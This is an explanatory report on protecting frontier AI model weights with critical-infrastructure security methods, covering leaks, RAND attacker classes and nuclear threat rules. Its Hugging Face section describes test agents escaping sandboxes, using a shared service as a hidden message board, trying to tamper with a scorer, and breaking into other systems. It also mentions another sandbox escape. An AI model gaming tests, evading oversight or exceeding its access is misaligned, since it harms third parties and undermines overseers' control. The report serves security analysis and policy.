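# Critical infrastructure security rules and the protection of frontier AI model weights

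## Model weights, their copies and the parts of a security regime

Model weights are the numbers that training produces in an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and they determine most of what the model can do. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights fill a file of a few terabytes, and developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train such a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

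Critical infrastructure security rules are the laws, standards and inspections that governments use to protect facilities a country relies on, such as power grids and nuclear and chemical plants. Governments wrote most of these rules before large AI models existed. Related rules protect classified government work. As frontier models have become more valuable to companies and states, researchers and officials have begun to ask whether the same methods could protect model weights from theft. The answer depends partly on facts about the file that stores the weights, including what it contains.

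### What a weight file contains

A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. To do this, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights through many successive layers. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The weights are fixed once training stops. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, called them "massive matrices" (large tables of numbers).

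Using a finished model is called inference. It runs the same multiplications with the weights held fixed, on largely standard software, so a thief needs little besides the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, names two further requirements. One is computing power for inference, which the report puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. Keeping the architecture secret gives weak protection, because many employees need to know it and a thief might work it out from the weights. Rebuilding the weights from nothing would mean paying for the training again. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023.

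A stolen copy can also do more than the product that customers buy. Filters that screen requests and replies usually run as separate software, so someone who steals the weights does not get them. Other safeguards are part of the weights, but *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, warns that a thief could remove them and distribute an unconstrained version at scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push developers towards caution.

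### How large the file is

The size follows from one multiplication. A parameter is a single learned number. Take a model with one trillion of them, a round figure chosen for easy arithmetic, and store each in two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes

A model with one trillion weights takes up two terabytes in the number formats FP16 and BF16, which use two bytes per weight, and one terabyte in FP8, which uses one. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a move towards shorter formats to speed up training and save power. Shorter formats also reduce the amount of data a thief has to steal.

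Model weights are easier to defend because they are so large. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich call them "uniquely defensible" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. An engineer could memorise an algorithm or pass it on in conversation, but nobody can do that with terabytes of data, and a transfer of that size is harder to hide. Egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave a protected environment, rest on this reasoning. But two terabytes fit on an ordinary portable drive, so a defence that monitors only the network could miss someone carrying the weights out of the building.

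The thief also doesn't need a data centre like the developer's. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the one-byte version of the example above. Serving millions of users would take many such servers, but a state that wanted the model for its own analysts or hackers could manage with far fewer.

### Where the copies sit

A developer needs more than one copy of a model's weights. RAND sorted the places that need protection into five environments: training, research, internal use, service to the public over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

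During training, the weights are held in the memory of thousands of chips. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that lasts for weeks. The training software therefore saves frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume. A checkpoint usually also stores values needed only for training, so it can be larger than the finished model file. A checkpoint from late in a run is close to the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey of the most widely used security standards, describes checkpoints as both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model. It lists the failure to define weights and checkpoints as critical data among the main gaps in those standards. An operator could therefore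 comply with one of them while protecting checkpoint storage no better than any other disk.

Research and evaluation create more copies, as staff adjust the model and test what it can do. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops, and expected developers to scale this back. Outside testers become custodians of the weights only if they receive a copy. A government evaluator can send questions through the developer's interface without receiving one, but an agency that runs the model on its own classified computers holds a full copy, and the developer then depends on that agency's security.

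The finished model is the version most worth stealing, and once it goes on sale it also has the most copies, in the most varied places. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper that proposes a software defence for models in service, contrasts training, which tends to run on purpose-built clusters under tight control, with inference, which spreads over rented chips, shared data centres and many regions and uses the same unchanged weights for millions of requests.

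### Who controls the places

Developers cannot access some of those copies. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. According to *Data protection*, a page of AWS's technical documentation, Amazon keeps one deployment account per model provider in each region and copies the provider's inference and training software into it. Amazon's staff own and run these accounts, and the providers cannot access them or their logs. The page does not mention weights, but Bedrock could not answer a request without them. This arrangement keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but it also means the developer relies on Amazon to notice if anyone tampers with the copy.

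A data centre that carries a developer's name may have several owners. The property news outlet Bisnow reported that Lancium provides the power infrastructure and leases out the land at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. According to the *OpenAI* entry in Baxtel, a trade directory, Crusoe built eight data centre buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November 2026, reports that Oracle owns the chips and estimates that their computing power equals that of about a million of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Microsoft would take over another construction project at the complex, making it OpenAI's neighbour.

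In a second case, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX, which also develops AI. Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the deal covers more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Upstox, Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, said that inference for its Claude models would start ramping up there within days. Claude can run on those chips only if its weights are in their memory, so the weights are now in a competitor's building.

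The usual pattern of custody looks like this, though contracts vary:

| Place | Copy | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Weights in chip memory, changing as training proceeds | The developer runs the job; a cloud company may own the chips and a landlord the building |
| Checkpoint storage | A series of saved copies | The developer, often on a cloud company's disks |
| Research and evaluation | Finished and near-finished models | The developer's staff, sometimes with contractors |
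| Inference sites | Many identical copies of the finished model | The developer or a cloud company, often in a landlord's building |
| Cloud partner's own service | A copy that the developer delivers for resale | The cloud company |
| Government tester or on-premises customer | A full copy, if the developer hands one over | The agency or customer |

Contractors appear in nearly every row. They guard the gate, service the cooling and replace failed parts. RAND lists vendors with access to information as one route to theft.

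This spread conflicts with the most basic advice on the subject, which is to gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. RAND treats this step as a precondition for many other controls. Commercial pressure, however, encourages companies to spread their computing. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* counts Anthropic's use of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other suppliers as a strength, because it leaves room for error if one falls short. Research on standards does not yet adequately address the layers of ownership. The Foundation for American Innovation framed its analysis around training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, a sensible starting point that does not describe Abilene.

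### How theft differs from an outage

Security engineers distinguish between confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it) and availability (keeping a system working for those who depend on it). Infrastructure law emphasizes availability and physical safety more than confidentiality. Its drafters had in mind blackouts, radiation releases and clouds of toxic gas. People notice such events quickly, and the events end, even if the damage takes years to repair.

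*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), a paper on models that run on devices outside data centres, explains that a developer can cancel keys and cut off future updates but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted. Watermarks, which are hidden marks of ownership, can help prove where a model came from but cannot stop a thief from using it in private. A stolen copy loses commercial value as developers release better models, but it may remain useful for a cyberattack or a weapons programme for much longer.

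Stealing weights also leaves the original in place. A stocktake at a nuclear site can reveal missing uranium, but a developer whose weights have been stolen still has every file, and its service runs as before. Discovery therefore depends on someone noticing the intrusion or the transfer. RAND found that most advanced and persistent intruders go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only limited reassurance, because poor detection could explain it as well as good security could.

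Some practices that keep infrastructure running make model weights easier to steal. A grid operator protects the public with spare lines and backup plants. Spare copies of weights similarly protect a developer against a lost training run, but each one gives a thief another target. Grid rules exist to prevent a city from losing power, whereas cutting a data centre's outside links may be the right response to a suspected theft. Idle chips cost money and customers lose service, so an operator with an ambiguous alarm will hesitate to disconnect.

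Power companies and AI developers also have different incentives to invest in security. A power company loses revenue as soon as an outage begins and hears from its customers within the hour. A developer has commercial reasons to guard its weights, but IAPS argues that private firms underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, part of which falls on national security and other companies. This is the best argument for public rules, though it does not settle which rules. The closest precedent for the loss itself is classified work, where the original document also stays in its safe and a copied secret cannot be recalled. Power and chemical rules offer more guidance on how to place security duties on private companies. They also fit the other danger to AI data centres, which is sabotage that halts a service people depend on.

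### The parts of a security regime

A security regime is the full set of rules and practices a government uses to make sure that the owners of important sites protect them. The attacker comes first below because the rest depends on it. RAND observed that organisations without a shared view of the threat can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what strong security requires. The examples all come from the United States.

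1. A defined attacker tells a site what it must withstand: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives power reactors a design basis threat, a written description of the attacker they must be able to defeat, and RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are the nearest equivalent for weights.
2. A decision on who is covered separates the sites that matter from the rest, as when the Department of Homeland Security, under a chemical security programme whose legal authority lapsed in July 2023, used the amounts of listed chemicals on a site to help decide whether it was high-risk.
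3. Legal duties turn advice into obligation, and owners and operators of the high-voltage grid can face fines if they break the security standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.
4. Site protection keeps intruders away from whatever they came for, which at a nuclear power plant means barriers, alarms and armed guards.
5. Staff vetting deals with people who are allowed inside, and in classified work an employee needs both a clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a job that requires the particular information.
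6. Protection of the computers covers attacks that never touch the fence, so the grid standards require operators to place important control systems behind an electronic perimeter with controlled entry points.
7. Checks show whether any of this works, and at least once every three years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests each nuclear power plant with a mock assault.

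## Documented leaks and intrusions at AI companies

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that an outsider stole the weights of a closed frontier model, one whose developer does not release the weights. The International AI Safety Report had found the same a year earlier, and the incidents disclosed during 2026 did not change that finding. The January 2026 conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerned trade secrets about chips and data centres, not weights.

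In other incidents, outsiders have published weights that a developer had shared with them, taken information about models, and used models without permission. In July 2026, a developer's AI agents broke into another company.

### Weights that recipients passed on

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers had to apply for the weights, which Meta released case by case under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link through which anyone could download the files. Meta asked websites to take down copies but could not recover those already downloaded. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which is far less than a current frontier model and small enough to share over an ordinary home internet connection.

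Meta had screened the applicants, but no technical control stopped an approved one from copying the files. The licence was legally binding, but Meta could enforce it only against someone it could identify. The leak probably did little commercial damage, because in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the successor model, Llama 2, and use it in their own products.

Mistral, a French developer that does sell access to its models, suffered a similar leak within a year. In late January 2024 someone posted a model named Miqu on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked an older model. The copy was quantised, meaning it stored each weight in fewer bits and lost a little accuracy. Mensch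 said it also carried a watermark, but the file still spread.

Neither case required a break-in, because the developer had sent the files out itself. Guards, alarms and egress limits at the developer's own site would therefore have made no difference. Each company could have limited the risk earlier, when it decided who should receive a full copy of the model and who needed only to query it on the company's machines.

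### Thefts of information about models

The earliest known intrusion at a leading developer was at OpenAI in early 2023, and no model weights were taken. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story reprinted by The Star, reports that a hacker entered the company's internal messaging systems and took details of its designs from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to the story.

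OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach did not become public until July 2024, when two people described it anonymously to a newspaper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other adversaries. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner. He called the dismissal politically motivated, but the company denied that the security concerns had led to it.

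How the hacker got in is not public, so the missing safeguard can only be inferred. The forum evidently contained sensitive design information but was less well protected than the systems that stored the models. A limit on large data transfers would not have helped, because a discussion of a training method may fill only a few pages. Such information is also more useful to a rival developer, which has the computing power to apply it, than to a criminal who wants a working model.

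Suppliers hold some of this information too. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training material for AI developers, suffered a breach that was public by April 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the thieves got in through a compromised open-source tool Mercor used and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Much of it was personal information about job candidates, but Mercor also handled data from AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. The size of model weights makes them hard to steal only if someone limits or monitors outgoing traffic. If the reported figure is right, the thieves took twice as much data as the weights of a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter.

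A compromised software component also reached OpenAI. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reports the company's statement that the attackers did not breach customer data. OpenAI told users of its Mac applications to update them before 12 June 2026.

Some leaks involve no attacker. In March 2026, Anthropic published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public incident database. The code exposed proprietary technology and internal plans. Access controls and staff vetting do little to prevent such mistakes, but checking the release's contents might have caught this one.

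### Using a model without taking it

In April 2026 Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models, but an unauthorised group also gained access. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, and that the group located the model using information about Anthropic's practices from the breach of Mercor, another Anthropic supplier. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said at the time that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor.

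Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a similar case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April led the company to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had obtained a digital key and used models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. It is unclear whether the same group was involved in both cases. Anthropic found that nobody had taken weights or customer data or breached its core networks.

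Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. Meta couldn't do the same for LLaMA because the weights were already on other people's machines. But the contractors were still able to use Anthropic's restricted model until someone outside the company noticed.

Customers can also copy some of a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate another model by using that model's answers as training data. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and the dispute is about rivals who do it without permission. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities in this way, according to the OECD entry, and US agencies warned about such campaigns in September 2026. The imitation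 may be weak on subjects that the rival's questions did not cover, but the rival can still gain much of what the original developer paid for. Vaults, guards and egress limits on the weights do not prevent distillation, because the rival gets the answers through the service that the developer sells. Developers can guard against it by checking who opens accounts and monitoring for patterns of use that no ordinary customer would produce.

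### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that models it had been testing were responsible.

The models were running as agents, meaning that software let them issue commands and act on the results over many steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks named ExploitGym. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Many agents were looking for a way to cheat, and nearly all the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

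The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access. But all the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had internet access so that it could download them. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to use it as a message board and to reach the internet.

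METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the results. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. OpenAI's internal scorer differed from the published version they had read about, and the effort did not improve their scores.

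At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform and what OpenAI calls limited private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is consistent with this account. It reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models on the site. The company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events but had not yet finished checking whether the agents had reached customer data.

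Between 13 and 19 July, the agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, their own developer, and reached stored cloud credentials. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data and did not mention any theft of weights in its account. Its later changes included tighter controls on access to model weights.

Isolation was the first safeguard to fail, because a shared service connected machines that were meant to be separate. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service. The company then missed a chance to stop them. One team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not recognize the significance. They had the service rebuilt, which wiped the message board, and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents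 had a new message board and had regained access to the internet.

These tests also ran without OpenAI's monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

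The evidence for these failures comes mostly from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR and Redwood limited their review to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and Greenblatt notes that the effectiveness of the safeguards and the extent of the compromise were outside their scope. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller has since traced the agents' activity back to 13 May, when they used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face. Neither Wiedermann-Moeller nor the researchers who reviewed the findings saw evidence that this earlier attempt had succeeded. OpenAI said its incident report had covered the May event, though the researchers thought the probing went further than the report described.

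The day before OpenAI accepted responsibility, it had described another escape, in which a pre-release model got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

### Rules written for human intruders

Infrastructure rules generally address outsiders who break in and trusted employees who abuse their access. Hugging Face faced something close to an outsider, but OpenAI's attackers fit neither category because they were agents the company had placed inside its own perimeter and given computing power. Their backgrounds could not have been checked, and they had no career or liberty to lose. Their number also grew within days, without anyone recruiting them.

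The controlled entry points in the grid standards still apply, because they work whether the attacker is a person or a program. However, they would have to cover outgoing as well as incoming traffic, and a regulator would have to treat every service that isolated machines share as an entry point. The testing schedule is harder to carry over. A three-year cycle of mock assaults may suit a nuclear plant, but OpenAI may test several new models in one summer, and each might find a flaw that the last one missed. A test of the isolation would need to come before each test of a stronger model, rather than on a fixed schedule.

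The response also has to be faster. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, the agents had developed a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack material. The company instead used a model with downloadable weights on its own machines. Rules that set deadlines for investigating incidents should allow for blocked requests like these.

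OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, which limits how far this case generalises. When it later repeated such tests with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, it found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The agents were seeking test answers, not weights, but an agent that gains administrator access for one purpose can use it for another. OpenAI also warns that people may use comparable models for deliberate attacks. The case is strong enough to count a developer's own models, alongside human intruders, among the attackers that a site must withstand.

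### Why the record is thin

For most of this period, US companies had little obligation to report the theft of a model. State data breach laws mainly protect personal information, and a thief can copy model weights without accessing customer records. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2023. Companies also have commercial reasons to stay silent, since news of a breach may worry customers and investors and help other attackers find targets.

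Companies have become more open since then. Hugging Face published its account within days of the break-in, and OpenAI and Anthropic both issued detailed reports in August 2026. Those reports still cover only what each company noticed and chose to include. Anthropic redacted one incident entirely, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents involving its agents only after third parties had made them public. One of these involved the software repository RubyGems. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's staff learned of their agents' role only after an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective, had found the activity.

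Companies can disclose only the incidents they notice, and poor record-keeping is likely to make them notice fewer. Anthropic discovered that, from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting on the platforms where contractors rate its models had switched off both its filters for biological weapons and the logging of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The lapse concerned misuse of the models, not theft, and a later review found no clearly concerning case. But Anthropic concluded from the lapse that it was more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

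The known cases are also unrepresentative. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because the people responsible posted the files. A government that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so the most serious kind of theft is the least likely to become known. The incidents are better evidence of which safeguards fail than of how often states have tried to steal weights or succeeded.

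The table lists the leaks and intrusions by asset and type of route. Where a company has not published the cause, the last column is an inference.

| Incident | Asset | Route by category | Safeguard missing or insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | Design details from staff discussions | Outside intrusion into internal messaging | Strong protection for design information |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Full weights | Unauthorised onward sharing | Technical control over recipients' copies |
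| Mistral's Miqu, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Leak by a customer's employee | Control over customers' copies |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | Accidental publication | Check of a release's contents |
| Mercor, public by April 2026 | Reportedly 4 terabytes, including personal data | Compromised software component | Supplier security and limits on outgoing data |
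| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Contractor access | Limits on vendors' access, and monitoring |
| OpenAI staff devices, 2026 | Access to two devices | Compromised software component | Checks on outside software |
| Distillation of Claude, alleged in 2026 | Capabilities, through the model's answers | Mass use of customer accounts | Account checks and monitoring of use |
| Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026 | Internal data, credentials and control of servers | AI agents that escaped a test environment | Isolation, monitoring and escalation of early warnings |

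## Deciding which attackers to defend against

The attackers in the known incidents range from a customer's employee who shared a copy of a model to several hundred AI agents working together. Foreign intelligence services, which worry governments most, hardly appear in the public record. A developer has to decide how strong an attacker to prepare for, because guards, isolation and vetting all cost money and slow research. US nuclear regulators had to make the same decision in the 1970s, and they put it in writing.

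### The nuclear design basis threat

The design basis threat describes the attackers that nuclear sites must defend against. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, it has been in federal regulations since 1979, and sites must defend against it "with high assurance". It appears in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1).

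The public text of the rule, eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who are dedicated, have military training and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to find the equipment that matters. They may arrive as one group, as several groups at different entrances or as separate individuals, and they may use force, stealth or deception. They have automatic weapons, explosives, incapacitating agents and vehicles for land and water. An insider may help them passively, by supplying information, or actively, for instance by disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rule also lists an internal threat, vehicle bombs on land and water, and "a cyber attack", but it gives no further detail about the cyber attack.

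The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb secret. Its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that explains the present rule, leaves details such as specific weapons to separate "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need for the information may read. These documents are guidance, so the Commission can update them without a new public rulemaking if the changes stay within the scope of the published text.

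Some members of the public called this secret rulemaking. Industry representatives also objected, and wanted the documents made part of the rule so that companies would have a say in changes. The Commission replied that the published text contained every legal duty and gave people enough to comment on. But outsiders cannot judge whether the secret figures are high enough. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that secrecy had made it hard for the Commission to calm public concern.

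### Who sets the threat and revises it

The Commission collects no intelligence of its own. When GAO reviewed the process, the Commission's threat specialists studied other agencies' reports and reconsidered the threat twice a year. They look for tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. They do not plan for the worst case, because there is no limit to the attacks someone can imagine. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies comment on the specialists' proposals, and the commissioners decide.

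Most revisions have followed an attack. The Commission added the vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it increased the assumed number of attackers and the assumed size of the bomb. In 2005 Congress ordered the Commission to consider twelve factors, including suicide attacks and help from several employees, but did not require it to adopt them.

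Deciding how many attackers nuclear plants should be able to defend against took considerable judgement. Some commenters wanted plants to prepare for about 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission answered that official reports had counted those attacks differently, one as four separate hijackings and another as a single attack by four teams. It based its own figure partly on a statistical analysis of hundreds of terrorist attacks.

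GAO found the process generally logical but was uneasy about the industry's influence. The specialists had dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected, partly because of cost. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The commissioners then left out two weapons that the specialists thought attackers could plausibly use. They had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably handle, and officials told GAO that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion. An AI regulator would probably face stronger industry pressure, because developers know far more about their own systems than any agency does.

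### Where the operator's duty ends

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) excuses reactor owners from designing their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Commission adopted the rule when people feared that Cuba might strike plants in Florida.

The Commission limits the design basis threat to the largest attacker that it believes a private security force can reasonably defeat. Private guards generally have only the weapons that civilians can buy, so the Commission does not require a plant to shoot down an airliner. That job belongs to the military and the aviation agencies. Although owners do not have to stop such an attack, orders that the Commission issued in 2002 and 2006 require them to prepare to limit the damage from a crash.

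Commenters asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to draw a clear line between the owner's job and the government's. The Commission refused, saying a fixed boundary was neither possible nor desirable. It expects guards facing a stronger force to keep resisting while outside help is on its way, though less and less effectively. It also defines the threat by what the attackers can do, regardless of who sent them.

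### Sabotage and theft

Section 73.1 contains one design basis threat for sabotage and another for theft. The sabotage version concerns attackers who want to release radiation, and it applies to power reactors and some fuel plants. The theft version concerns attackers who want material for a bomb, and it applies to fuel plants that hold roughly five kilograms or more of highly enriched uranium, or two of plutonium. The theft version also covers diversion, in which someone with lawful access takes the material. Power reactors have to meet only the sabotage version, partly because spent fuel is too large, hot and radioactive to attract thieves.

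The two public descriptions are nearly identical, and the Commission keeps the differences in its guidance classified. Other rules show more clearly what a defence against theft involves. Under eCFR's *Performance capabilities for fixed site physical protection systems*, a site must keep unauthorised people, vehicles and materials out of the areas that hold bomb material. It must also ensure that the material leaves only in authorised and confirmed forms and amounts. The same rule requires barriers that channel people and goods towards exit control points and delay a thief long enough for a response to prevent the removal.

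These exit rules make the theft version the closer model for weights. A saboteur who reaches the right equipment can succeed even if guards catch him on the way out, but a thief also has to get away with the material. Similarly, an intruder who reaches the weights has not stolen the model until he moves terabytes of data out of the building. An egress limit, like the barriers at a fuel plant, slows the removal until somebody notices. The requirement to confirm what leaves would apply well when a developer sends a copy to a cloud partner or a government tester. Diversion also fairly describes the LLaMA and Miqu leaks.

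The Commission also considers how useful the stolen material would be. In 2005 it exempted the Catawba nuclear plant from some of its rules against theft for a test of four fuel assemblies containing plutonium. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and plutonium made up less than six per cent of the fuel. A thief would have needed a large amount of fuel and an elaborate process to extract enough plutonium for a weapon. By the same reasoning, a regulator could require less protection for an encrypted copy of the weights whose keys are elsewhere, and more for a compressed copy that is ready to run.

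A design basis threat for model weights would need to describe cyber attack in much more than three words, because it is the most likely way to steal the weights. An AI data centre would also need a design basis threat for sabotage if people came to depend on its services.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind them. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attacks up to OC3. The scheme is based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government national security specialists.

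A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), repeats the class definitions unchanged. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker class | Matching level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | SL1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
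| OC2 | SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

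Besides money and staff, OC4 and OC5 attackers have legal cover from a state and access to communications networks. OC5 attackers also use infrastructure and access that a government has built up over decades. Budgets increase most between OC2 and OC3 and between OC4 and OC5, by a hundredfold each time. A developer that reaches SL4 has therefore prepared for an attacker with one hundredth of the OC5 budget.

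To connect attackers with defences, RAND's researchers listed 38 routes to the weights in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the primary security system
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery or placing a spy among job candidates

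Experts scored how feasible each attack route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scheme generally adds a defence against a route at the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. Eight routes were probably beyond OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for states. According to RAND, experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. A regulator would need classified intelligence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses, to settle those disagreements.

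Insiders are in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a crime syndicate, even though insiders have far less money. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

RAND defines the levels in terms of what a system can "likely" stop, and its scores describe one operation at a time. That matters because the top states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, though only some of these would be aimed at AI developers. Suppose that a site stops 95 per cent of such operations and faces 20 of them, each independent of the others. These figures are only for illustration. The chance that it stops all 20 is:

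0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The attackers would then have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A binding rule would need to state how reliable a defence must be and over what period.

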